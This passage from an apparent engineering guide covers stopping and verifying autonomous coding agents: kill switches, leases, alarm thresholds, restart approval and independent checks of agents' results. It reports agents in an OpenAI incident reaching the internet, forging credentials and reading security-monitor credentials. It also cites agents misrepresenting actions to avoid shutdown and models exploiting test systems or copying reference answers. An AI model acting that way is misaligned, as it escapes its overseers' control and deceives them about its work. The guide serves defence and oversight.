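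Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. Before the July incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. A builder can help by accepting "blocked" as a legitimate result, because an agent that the harness automatically sends back to try again is in the same position as OpenAI's agents were.

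The table has two thresholds for forbidden actions because some attempts are more likely to be innocent than others. A refused connection may come from a test script with an outdated address. An agent that is updating libraries has no innocent reason to contact the supervisor or edit a log, so the threshold for those actions is one attempt. Turner reports that the NCSC advises organisations to identify such "red lines" before deployment.

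The last row needs names and telephone numbers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC recommends naming who is responsible for agents' operations in higher-risk work and having the ability to intervene. On a weekend, this means an engineer who is awake or will be woken by an alarm, and who can give the order to stop the agent without asking a manager.

### A stop that works without the agent's cooperation

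The simplest stop is an instruction in the system prompt to stop when asked. It is worth including because a cooperative agent can leave its work tidy, but the company should not count it as a safeguard. In a long run, the harness compresses earlier text to make room for new text, and an important constraint can be lost. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions for this reason, and warns organisations not to rely on prompting alone. An attacker can also use text in a web page to get the agent to ignore the stop instruction.

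The agent may also resist being stopped. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that agents can misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown, though they don't say how often this happens. In the July incident, one agent complained on the message board that another's programs were blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. Those requests came from other agents, not from OpenAI's staff, but they show that a stop can be ignored when it is only a message.

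A stop mechanism outside the model can still be within the agent's reach. During the incident, OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets, and Axios reports that these included sensor credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the alarms that should stop it. The builder should therefore put the supervisor on the reach map and check that no chain of permissions leads from an agent to the supervisor. The harness alone is a weaker choice for this job because it runs the agents' tool calls, and their builds may fill its disk.

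### What each means of stopping leaves running

Turner quotes the NCSC's advice that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous agents immediately. The agency adds that this may take more than stopping the AI process, and it mentions controls that cut network access and the connection to the model. Each of these leaves something running:

| Means | What it stops | What can continue |
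|---|---|---|
| Ending the process | The agent's loop and the commands in its sandbox | Sub-agents in other sandboxes, builds already under way, scheduled jobs |
| Revoking credentials | New requests to services that check them | Sessions already open, local commands, accounts the agent has created for itself |
| Cutting the network | Traffic between the sandbox and other systems | Local commands, and jobs that other machines have already accepted |
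| Cutting the model service | New decisions by every agent that uses the connection | Scripts, builds and scheduled jobs that need no model |

Cutting off access to the model service is the best single measure against unknown sub-agents, because each one needs a model to decide what to do next. It fails if an agent has found another model to call. It also disrupts the company's other products if they use the same key, so the run should have its own key.

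Scheduled jobs are easy to forget because they are not running when the agents are stopped. Suppose agent 7 schedules a test run on the build server for 02:00 on Sunday, and an engineer stops all 20 agents at 23:00 on Saturday. At 02:00 the build server still starts the test, using its own credentials and network connection. The company can prevent this by making every job carry the identity of the run that created it. Before starting a job, the build server then checks with the supervisor that the run is still active. The supervisor should also cancel the run's unused approvals, which can otherwise remain valid for up to 30 minutes.

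Anyone who holds the key that signs a service's credentials can make a new credential whenever somebody revokes the old one, so the key itself has to be revoked. In the July incident, agents obtained the key with which OpenAI's package service signed its credentials and used it to forge an administrator's credential, which the service accepted.

OpenAI's account of its response shows that it can take days to find everything that is still running. In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods (groups of programs that run together) and removed 22 administrator accounts, all of which the models had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that every workload using the internal model's family had shut down. They later found one more version of the model, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

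Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend acting on four layers at once, as Help Net Security describes:

1. Revoke credentials and suspend sessions.
2. Block outbound traffic.
3. Disable tools and freeze the agent's state.
4. Restrict access to data and record more in the logs.

Their list omits the model service, which the NCSC's list includes, but a builder can add it. Acting on all layers at once saves time as well as covering gaps. If each of the four steps takes two minutes, the 20 agents may take up to 480 more actions before the last step is complete when an engineer does the steps in turn, but at most 120 when one command starts all four together.

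### Leases

Every measure so far depends on an order reaching the agents, which can't happen if the supervisor has crashed or a fault has cut it off from them. A lease solves this problem. It is a permission to work that expires after a short time unless a separate system renews it, so the work ends if no renewal arrives.

For the 20 agents, a ten-minute lease could work as follows:

1. At the start, the supervisor gives each agent's proxies permission to serve that agent for ten minutes. The connection to the model service has the same rule.
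2. Every two minutes, the supervisor checks that the agent is within its limits, that no alarm is open and that new log entries are arriving. If all is well, it renews the lease for another ten minutes.
3. The proxies check the lease before every request. Once it has expired, they refuse everything.
4. When the lease expires, the machine that hosts the sandbox also freezes it, which stops local commands that never contact a proxy.

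Sub-agents and scheduled jobs run under the parent's lease, so none of them can outlast it. The proxies and the host time the ten minutes on their own clocks, which the agents cannot change.

Step 2 matters because a lease that is renewed on a timer, with no checks, protects only against a supervisor that has stopped running. The renewal program will keep renewing the lease even while the agent is attacking another company.

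The length of the lease is a compromise. With a ten-minute lease, the agents keep working even if the supervisor misses four renewals in a row, which leaves enough time to restart it after an update. With a three-minute lease, one missed renewal stops all 20 agents. With a one-hour lease, the company would hardly notice an outage, but the agents could work unsupervised for an hour.

The closest thing to a lease in published guidance is the advice on how long credentials should last. The NCSC recommends the shortest viable lifetime, and ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that credentials expire when the job is complete. Under the second recommendation, a credential for a 72-hour job could stay valid for up to three days after the company loses contact with the agent holding it.

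### How much happens before a stop takes effect

The number of actions that agents can take between the start of a problem and the end of their work is

exposure = agents × action rate × (detection time + decision time + enforcement time)

Detection time runs from the first harmful action to the alarm. Decision time runs from the alarm to the order to stop. Enforcement time runs until the last agent has stopped. The 20 agents each act three times a minute, so the group takes 60 actions for every minute of delay. The times below are illustrative, except that the third row uses two targets that OpenAI published in August 2026:

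| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Enforcement | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | 1 minute | None | 1 minute | 120 |
| Engineer at a desk | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 1,800 |
| OpenAI's targets for alerting and deciding | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 3,900 |
| Hourly review of logs, engineer asleep | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 15 minutes | 7,200 |

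Thirty minutes of delay allows 1,800 actions. If the company loses contact with the agents, the ten-minute lease caps the number at 600 (20 × 3 × 10), because no lease can have more than ten minutes left. While contact holds, the lease does not speed up detection, and a supervisor that has not noticed a problem will keep renewing it.

Detection usually deserves attention first. In the July incident, agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the alert that exposed their activity came on 19 July. At the rate of the 20 agents, that 11-day gap would allow about 950,000 actions. Cutting a 30-minute decision to 15 minutes would prevent 900 of them. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, although it reached that view after improving the monitors with hindsight.

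The company can also use the formula in reverse. If it thinks it could review and undo 300 actions, it has five minutes for all three delays together, which rules out waiting for a person to decide. Rittenhouse and Johnson use a similar measure, "attack surface minutes", for how long a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. Help Net Security explains that a company can use their measure to determine when it has to replace manual triage with automatic containment. Rittenhouse and Johnson acknowledge that agents act in milliseconds while the measure counts minutes.

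Exposure measures how many actions an agent takes, but not how much harm each one does. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, less than the time between two actions of the agents in the example. No alarm would have helped, so a proxy has to refuse an irreversible action before it happens. One action can also start a script that sends 10,000 requests, so the proxies should limit requests and the amount of data too. Otherwise, the true exposure will be far larger than the formula predicts.

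### Monitor alarms and OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On 27 June 2026, an alert led OpenAI's responders to the agents' message board. OpenAI reports that on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to be stopped.

Under the rule OpenAI announced on 18 August, the same staff would have had to justify continuing. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also allows 30 minutes for issuing the alert, so a run can continue for an hour even if both targets are met.

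The rule changes what happens when nobody is sure whether to stop. People who have to find a reason to stop will often let an expensive run continue, because early evidence is usually ambiguous and what would be lost by stopping is obvious. But the rule still relies on somebody answering the page. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if the paged staff do not respond within a short period, much as a lease expires if nobody renews it. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems. It is also developing tools that let responders halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task, without tracking down each run.

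OpenAI requires monitoring for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) and for evaluations, when either uses tools and involves models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to inference compute, the computing that runs the models, though this varies substantially between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that the figure reflects internal research and that OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it monitors. At the same ratio, a weekend's work that costs $10,000 in model calls would need another $2,000 for monitoring. A company might spend much less by monitoring only tool calls with a cheaper model, but it might also miss more problems.

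Part of the monitoring involves reading the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including work at Anthropic, has found such reasoning to be an unreliable guide to a model's goals. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in this reasoning. Outsiders cannot easily check how well this works.

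The agents in the July incident were often very open in their reasoning, which made them easier to catch in hindsight than a more secretive agent would be. The company should therefore have some alarms that don't depend on the agent's reasoning. If a firewall records a completed connection from a sandbox to the internet, for example, that is enough to justify stopping the agent, whatever it wrote beforehand.

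### False alarms and critical services

Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend circuit breakers, controls that suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. They reason that an agent, unlike a person, will not reconsider when it sees a warning. The objection is that many alarms are false, especially at first. For example, an older detection system that is working as designed can flag an AI coding tool for starting many processes at once.

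Over 72 hours, the filter described earlier would raise about 259 false alarms and catch about 26 serious attempts, so roughly one alarm in 11 would be genuine. If every alarm paused all 20 agents for half an hour, the false alarms alone would require nearly 130 hours of pauses in a 72-hour run, and almost no work would get done. If each alarm paused only the agent concerned, the false alarms would take up at most 130 of the run's 1,440 agent-hours, or 9%. Checking every alarm for five minutes would take about 24 hours in total, so engineers would have to work in shifts.

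If there are ten false alarms for every genuine one, an automatic pause is worthwhile when a justified pause prevents more than ten times the harm that an unjustified one causes. Pausing agents that update libraries easily meets this condition, because an unjustified pause delays one agent by half an hour, while a justified one might stop a faulty package that would otherwise have reached every customer. The company can pause single agents automatically and stop the whole group when several agents trigger alarms together, or when an alarm concerns something they share.

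The trade-off can be different for an agent that keeps a service running. For example, if an agent reroutes card payments when a bank's connection fails, a false alarm that stops it during an outage leaves shops unable to take payments. An outsider who learns that a certain phrase in a support message triggers the alarm can also shut the service down at will.

In their joint guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person. They also recommend automatic restrictions on an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and graceful degradation, which means that a system keeps working in part when some of its functions fail. For example, an alarm could remove the payments agent's permission to change routes but still let it report faults, while ordinary software takes over routing using a fixed list of backup routes. Customers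 might wait longer for a payment, but the service would continue.

This arrangement requires somebody to maintain the fixed list and test that it still works. If a company will not do that work, its essential service will depend on an agent that it cannot stop without disrupting the service. The company will then hesitate to stop the agent even when an alarm is genuine, which is a good reason not to give the agent that job. The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks would rule out that job anyway.

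### Immediate and orderly stops

An immediate stop interrupts the agent mid-action, while an orderly stop lets it reach a safe point first. In an orderly stop, the harness gives the agent no new work, lets the current command finish and saves the state of the task. The supervisor ends the work after a fixed time, perhaps two minutes, even if the agent hasn't reached a safe point.

A two-minute warning gives each agent time for about six more actions, or 120 across the group. That is acceptable when an agent has finished, used up its allowance, made no progress or reported an impossible task. An agent should get no warning after a forbidden action or a serious alarm, because a hijacked agent could use the time to delete evidence or start a job elsewhere. The proxies also cut access at once when contact is lost, since nobody is there to supervise an orderly stop. An engineer who orders a stop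 by hand can choose whether to give the warning.

Stopping an agent immediately can itself cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and is stopped after 6,000. Neither database now holds all the customers, and some programs look in the old one while others look in the new one. The company can prevent this with a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies together or not at all. If a job is too big for one transaction, the harness can record each completed step so that an engineer knows where to resume or what to undo.

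The 20 agents are easier to stop because they write only to their own branches and engineers decide what to merge, so an abandoned branch does no harm. Agents 3 and 7 are a partial exception because their programs depend on each other. If agent 7's half is unfinished, engineers should merge neither program. In general, an agent is safe to stop at any moment if its changes take effect only when somebody else accepts them. Builders who can arrange the work this way should do so before designing an elaborate shutdown procedure.

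After an immediate stop, the host should freeze the sandbox and keep its disk and memory as evidence.

European law will require some companies to provide such a stop. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), people overseeing systems that the Act classes as high-risk must be able to intervene or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". For the payments agent, a button that left half the routes changed would probably fail this test. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 14* says that oversight should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

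The article does not yet apply. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it along with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the new date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amending regulation also allows exceptions to some requirements, possibly including this one, for certain products where other EU law protects people at least as well.

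Agents that update a company's own libraries probably fall outside the high-risk categories. A company whose agents are high-risk should treat the article's requirements as a minimum. A stop button needs a person to press it, and the article's wording alone would not require a company to build a lease or an automatic stop for times when nobody is watching, such as a weekend.

### Approving a restart

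Many people should be able to stop the 20 agents, because a mistaken stop only loses some working time. Any engineer on call, any member of the security staff and the supervisor itself can order a stop without permission. Restarting the agents should be limited to a few people, because a mistaken restart can repeat the original damage.

OpenAI took the compromised package service offline on 5 July and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for the response understood what the message board meant. Agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI has since said it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

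Two people should approve a restart of the 20 agents, and at least one of them should have no stake in the deadline. The engineering lead, who wants the libraries finished by Monday, can explain why the work matters but should not have the final word. The approvers could ask for the following:

1. An explanation of the cause, with evidence that the company has closed the route the agents used. If nobody can explain the cause, the agents restart without the permission that made the problem possible, or not at all.
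2. A list of every sub-agent, scheduled job and account that the run created, checked against the live systems.
3. New credentials to replace any that the agents could have read.
4. A decision on which notes and private caches to keep. A restart that loads the agents' old notes can also load the text that misled them.
5. A trial with one agent, in working hours, before the other 19 start.

The last item follows the NCSC's suggestion that organisations run early experiments during office hours, when more people are available to watch, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly recommend reducing an agent's autonomy and access after failures. OpenAI now approves restarts one workload at a time, each with its own network restrictions and monitoring. It did not automatically let even lower-risk cyber evaluations resume.

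Each of these steps takes time, and the company should decide before the run how much delay it will accept. If an alarm stops the agents at 23:00 on Saturday and nobody who can approve a restart is available until 09:00 on Monday, the group loses 34 hours, or 680 of its 1,440 agent-hours. An engineer who knows this may be reluctant to press the button. The company can pay a second approver to be on call, or it can tell the engineer in writing that it will accept a late library update if an alarm turns out to be false.

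## Having results checked by a party the agent cannot influence

By Monday morning, the 20 agents have submitted changes to 800 programs and reported that every program works with its new library. Suppose 100 of the changes are wrong. The company needs to find them before customers do, but the agents' reports don't help, because the reports on wrong changes read the same as the others.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured how coding agents perform without feedback from an outside check. Ten current agents were given 280 chains of 20 requests, in which each request built on the code from the previous one. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agents never learned the grades. On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of the chains. They tended to submit a change once their own tests passed, though passing those tests barely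 lowered the chance of a mistake.

Code that had passed the hidden tests was nearly as good a base for further work as the human developers' code. Requests that followed an undetected mistake failed about twice as often. Some of those requests were harder to begin with, but they still failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from correct code. The company should therefore check each program as an agent finishes it. Otherwise, if agent 3's half of a linked pair is wrong, agent 7 may spend the weekend fitting its half to the mistake.

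### Separation of duties

Long before computers, businesses addressed this problem with the principle that the person who orders goods should not approve payment for them. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson built this principle, called separation of duties, into a model of computer security. They argued that businesses care more about preventing fraud and error than about secrecy. In their model, users can change important data only through approved procedures, and no one can complete a sensitive transaction alone. For a purchase, different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. If the goods never arrive, the invoice has no delivery record to match, whatever the buyer claims. The model also bars anyone who certifies a procedure from running it.

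Their model fails if the people involved conspire, so they suggested choosing staff for a task at random, which makes a conspiracy hard to arrange. Copies of one AI model can cause the same failure without conspiring if they make the same mistake.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend separation of duties for agents too, with roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". They don't define these roles, but the names suggest one agent that plans, one that gathers information and one that acts. None of the three checks results. (Elsewhere, the agencies recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before they start.) A builder who follows the list literally would still need a verifier. For the 20 agents, the company could divide the duties like this:

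| Duty | Who has it | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Set the task and the acceptance criteria | Engineers | Change the criteria during the run without a second engineer |
| Do the work | Agents | See the held-back tests, or publish |
| Check the result | Verification service, and engineers for some changes | Edit the result |
| Release the result | Release service | Run the agents' code, or publish anything without a matching approval |

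A verifier must not edit the change it is checking. If it finds a fault, it should send the change back, because nobody would have checked a repair it made itself. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), one model reviewed and revised another's draft, and the reviewer sometimes replaced a correct part of the program with one that failed hidden tests.

### From submission to release

1. Before the run, engineers write the acceptance criteria and store them where no agent can write. For a library update, these could be a list of tests that must pass, the files an agent may change, and a rule that payment amounts stay the same.
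2. The engineers hold back some of the tests and all reference answers.
3. When an agent submits a program, it loses write access to that branch. The verification service fetches the change itself from the code server and ignores the agent's description of it.
4. The service rebuilds the program on a fresh machine, replaces the agent's copies of the test files with the engineers' originals, and runs the tests.
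5. The service signs a record that contains the fingerprints of the change, the tests and the finished package, the verdict, and anything it did not check.
6. The release service compares the package with the signed record and publishes it with a credential that neither the agents nor the verification service can use.

The first step mostly protects against the company's own staff. An engineer who writes the criteria after seeing the results, with a deadline that afternoon, will tend to write criteria that the results meet.

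**Held-back tests.** Models use reference answers when they can find them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that the research team at the coding-tool maker Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix from the change history or the web in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If these second-hand figures are right, the model could have solved most of those tasks without copying, so a builder can't assume that an agent will look up answers only when a task is too hard for it.

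Engineers who have updated a few programs by hand for comparison should keep those versions off the code server until the run ends. They should also compare the agents' pass rates on visible and hidden tests. If agents pass 99% of the visible tests and 80% of the hidden ones, they are probably writing code to fit the visible tests.

The verifier's replies can also reveal hidden tests, but an agent needs some reply to correct its work. Cuadron and Gupta's agents completed 59% of the chains, up from 51%, when they were told "verification failed" after each failed request and had one chance to repair it. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of bare rejection. But the repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which a change broke something that had worked. The company could divide its hidden tests into two sets.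 The verifier would name failing tests from the larger set and allow two repairs. The smaller set would run once, at the end, and only the engineers would see the result.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) shows that a false claim can sway a verifier even when it has all the evidence. An agent had sorted 21 files correctly, but the AI judge checking its work was told that an expert had independently verified that the agent failed. The judge confirmed that all 21 files were in place, as it had without the false statement, but then marked a requirement as unmet on a reading it called "debatable" and gave the work 45%. A false report of success could presumably lead a judge to pass work that had failed. The company should therefore stop giving the agents' summaries to the model that reviews their changes.

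Checking the work on a fresh machine catches results that succeed only in the agent's sandbox, for instance because the agent installed a package by hand or altered the program that runs the tests. But the submitted code still runs during the check and could tamper with the result. The service should therefore run the code on one machine and compare its output with the expected answers on another. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, the grader ran in a separate container (an isolated software environment) and received only the changes that the agent had committed. While building the grader, they still found ways to defeat it and had to block those loopholes. ASD's ACSC and its partners refer readers to a framework called SLSA for the software's path from source code to customer.

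A reviewer's verdict is not enough without evidence that the review was done properly. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) is a developer's account of OpenTerminalAgent, a harness that runs coding agents from several companies and can have a model from one provider review another's work. A review counts only if the system can show that the reviewer received the complete material, gave a usable response, and was independent in provider and resources. A review program can finish without an error message even when these conditions are not met. For example, if a harness cuts a 9,000-line change to its first 2,000 lines, the reviewer may report no problems, and the log will show a completed review. Testing these requirements exposed defects in OpenTerminalAgent itself. The pilot covered only 20 pairs of agent turns and measured what reviewers found, so it cannot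 show whether the reviews improved the software.

### The same attempts, scored three ways

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code that exploited the test system to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

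| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same attempts by the same model. All three count any cheating that METR failed to detect as success. A company whose verifier accepts attempts that involve cheating could conclude that its agents are ready for jobs that last weeks, when they can manage about a day of skilled work.

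METR's post also shows that a verifier can be independent of the agent but not of the agent's owner. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. It advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Inside a company, the engineering lead who needs the libraries by Monday should not be able to withhold or overrule a failing verdict.

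### Tests that are wrong

Even tests that experts have checked can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 coding tasks with hidden tests, and three software engineers reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had often failed. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. The audit did not cover the 362 tasks outside this group.

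In one task, the model had to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A process that combined AI agents with a researcher's final judgement found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lenient that they let incomplete work pass. The engineers identified lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-based process, so AI auditors may be worse at noticing what a test leaves out. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench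 Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable, a figure that would not include lenient tests.

A company's own tests probably fit its programs better than a benchmark's tests would, because benchmark builders reuse tests written for one particular change. But a company can make the same mistakes. Before the run, it can check that the tests fail on an old version of a program and pass on one that an engineer has updated correctly. This would not have exposed the "get_annotation" fault, because the original developer's solution used that name. Two engineers who update the same program separately would be more likely to find it.

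Agents need a way to dispute a test, just as they need a way to report an impossible task. An engineer should then decide whether the test is wrong. Occasional unjustified rejections do little harm if the agent can respond. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected one in ten correct submissions, the completion rate fell by at most two percentage points.

### What each verifier catches and misses

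| Verifier | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Faults in behaviour that somebody thought to test | Everything else, and correct work in an unexpected form |
| Second model | Visible omissions and suspicious changes, at any hour | Plausible errors, especially those it would make itself |
| Person | Work that meets the criteria but not their purpose | Subtle faults in long changes, and more as the queue grows |
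| Observation of the real effect | Faults that nobody predicted | Rare or delayed effects, and it may come after the harm |

Builders often underestimate the value of observing what a change does. In the first example, the new library rounded amounts differently and the agent dismissed the failing test. The company could replay 50,000 recorded payments through the old and new versions of the program, without sending any money, and compare the amounts. If the rounding differed in 0.4% of cases, the replay would show about 200 differences. A test with five typical amounts would have a 98% chance of finding none (0.996⁵). If the company can't run a replay but can undo the change's effects, it can release the change to a few customers first.

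A second model is the least expensive check to add to fixed tests, but recent results are poor. Cuadron and Gupta had each of their ten models review 1,090 wrong changes, which agents had submitted as finished in the chains, and a correct version of each by the same author. The reviewers were right 53% of the time on average, little better than chance. Seven lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong changes, and the other three, which were strict, rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

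At those rates, a lenient reviewer would leave between 77 and 95 of the company's 100 wrong changes in place. A strict one would send back between 287 and 406 of the 700 correct changes. Even the strictest would miss at least 27 of the 100 wrong ones, because no model rejected wrong code more than 15 percentage points more often than correct code.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes two typical mistakes that model verifiers make. Lenient verifiers treat partial evidence as proof that a requirement is met, and strict ones add requirements that nobody set. A builder can reduce both mistakes by asking the model narrow questions, such as whether the change touches any file outside the permitted list. However, a program can answer that particular question more reliably than a model can.

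### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose the company finds a better reviewer, which misses only 20 of the 100 wrong changes. If it adds a second check that also misses 20%, independently of the first, only 4 wrong changes get through both. But if the two checks have similar weaknesses, the second might miss 70% of those 20, so 14 get through.

As with other layered safeguards, testing the second check alone would not reveal that it tends to miss the same changes as the first. It could miss 14 of the 20 changes that got past the first check and 6 of the 80 that the first check caught, but the test would show only that it missed 20 of 100.

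Let m be the share of wrong results that each check misses, and ρ (rho) the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checks to 1 for identical ones. The second check then misses the following share of whatever got past the first:

m + ρ(1 − m)

With m at 20%:

| Correlation of misses (ρ) | Share of the 20 that the second check misses | Wrong changes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4 |
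| 0.21 | 37% | 7 |
| 0.56 | 65% | 13 |
| 0.625 | 70% | 14 |
| 1 | 100% | 20 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared the errors AI judges made when choosing the better of two answers. The errors of ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

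Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges, which for n judges with correlation ρ is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ). By this measure, ten small models count as about 3.5 independent judges, and the three large ones as about 1.4. A majority vote of the large models was 93.3% accurate, compared with an average of 92% for a single model. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the vote was less accurate (68%) than the average model (71%).

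Choosing the second model from another company did not help much. Leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three models from Google. Pairing a leading model with a small one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine judges from seven model families. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member on any dataset.

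*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports contrary evidence from tests closer to agents' work, in which models had to check whether results met written requirements. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, errors overlapped by an average of only 20.6% in coding tasks and 16.1% in research tasks. If overlap means the errors two models share as a proportion of all the errors either makes, and both err equally often, each model repeats about a third of the other's coding errors. In the company's example, that would leave about 7 wrong changes instead of 14.

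The difference may come from the task, the models or the measure of overlap, so a company should test how much its own checks overlap. It can collect wrong results that its agents have submitted, then count how many each check misses and how many both miss. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains that a verifier can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss the ones that a particular model tends to make, which is why the results must come from the company's own agents. The sample also needs to be fairly large. If the first check misses 10 of 50 wrong results and the second misses 7 of those 10, the second check's true miss rate on such results could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

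The company should repeat the measurement whenever it upgrades its agents. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) kept the verifier fixed, varied the strength of the models solving mathematics problems, and found that the stronger models' remaining errors were subtler and harder for any given verifier to catch. A better agent makes fewer mistakes, but a verifier that worked well on the old agent may miss a larger share of the new agent's mistakes.

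When the same model serves as agent and verifier, it also tends to favour its own answers, a problem called self-preference. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from six models, including itself, in a fresh session that did not show who had written them. Models were consistently more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even after allowing for each model's general leniency. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested, all of which handle both images and text, and signs of favouritism among related models. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) cites earlier work from 2024 by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that language models preferred their own text even when other models' answers were better.

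Hiding the author's name is still sensible, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels bias verdicts in both directions. But the medical study found the effect even with the names hidden, so the company should also use a different model as the reviewer.

How well self-review works also depends on the model. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, self-review had opposite effects on coding models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One suggested explanation is that Claude Opus 4.7 had already caught most of what a second reading could find.

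### Redundant agents that validate each other

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend having redundant agents validate each other's outputs, but the evidence on shared errors gives little reason to rely on this. If the 20 agents run on the same model, agent 7's approval of agent 3's work adds least on the mistakes that model tends to make, which are the ones the company most needs to catch. Agents that check each other also need a way to communicate, which reopens the channel the company closed when it limited their messages to version notices.

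Disagreement between agents is more useful than agreement. If two agents update the same program separately and the results behave differently, at least one is probably wrong, and an engineer knows where to look. The verification service can compare the two results, so the agents don't need to communicate. Updating every program twice would double the cost of the run, so it makes sense only for the most important ones, such as those that handle payments. Matching results may still contain the same mistake, so they also have to pass the other checks.

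The agencies also recommend checking the critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources. This is better advice because the sources need not be AI models. For a payment program, the company could use the fixed tests, the replayed payments and the bank's statement. These may have faults, but they are unlikely to share the reviewing model's faults.

### How much people can review

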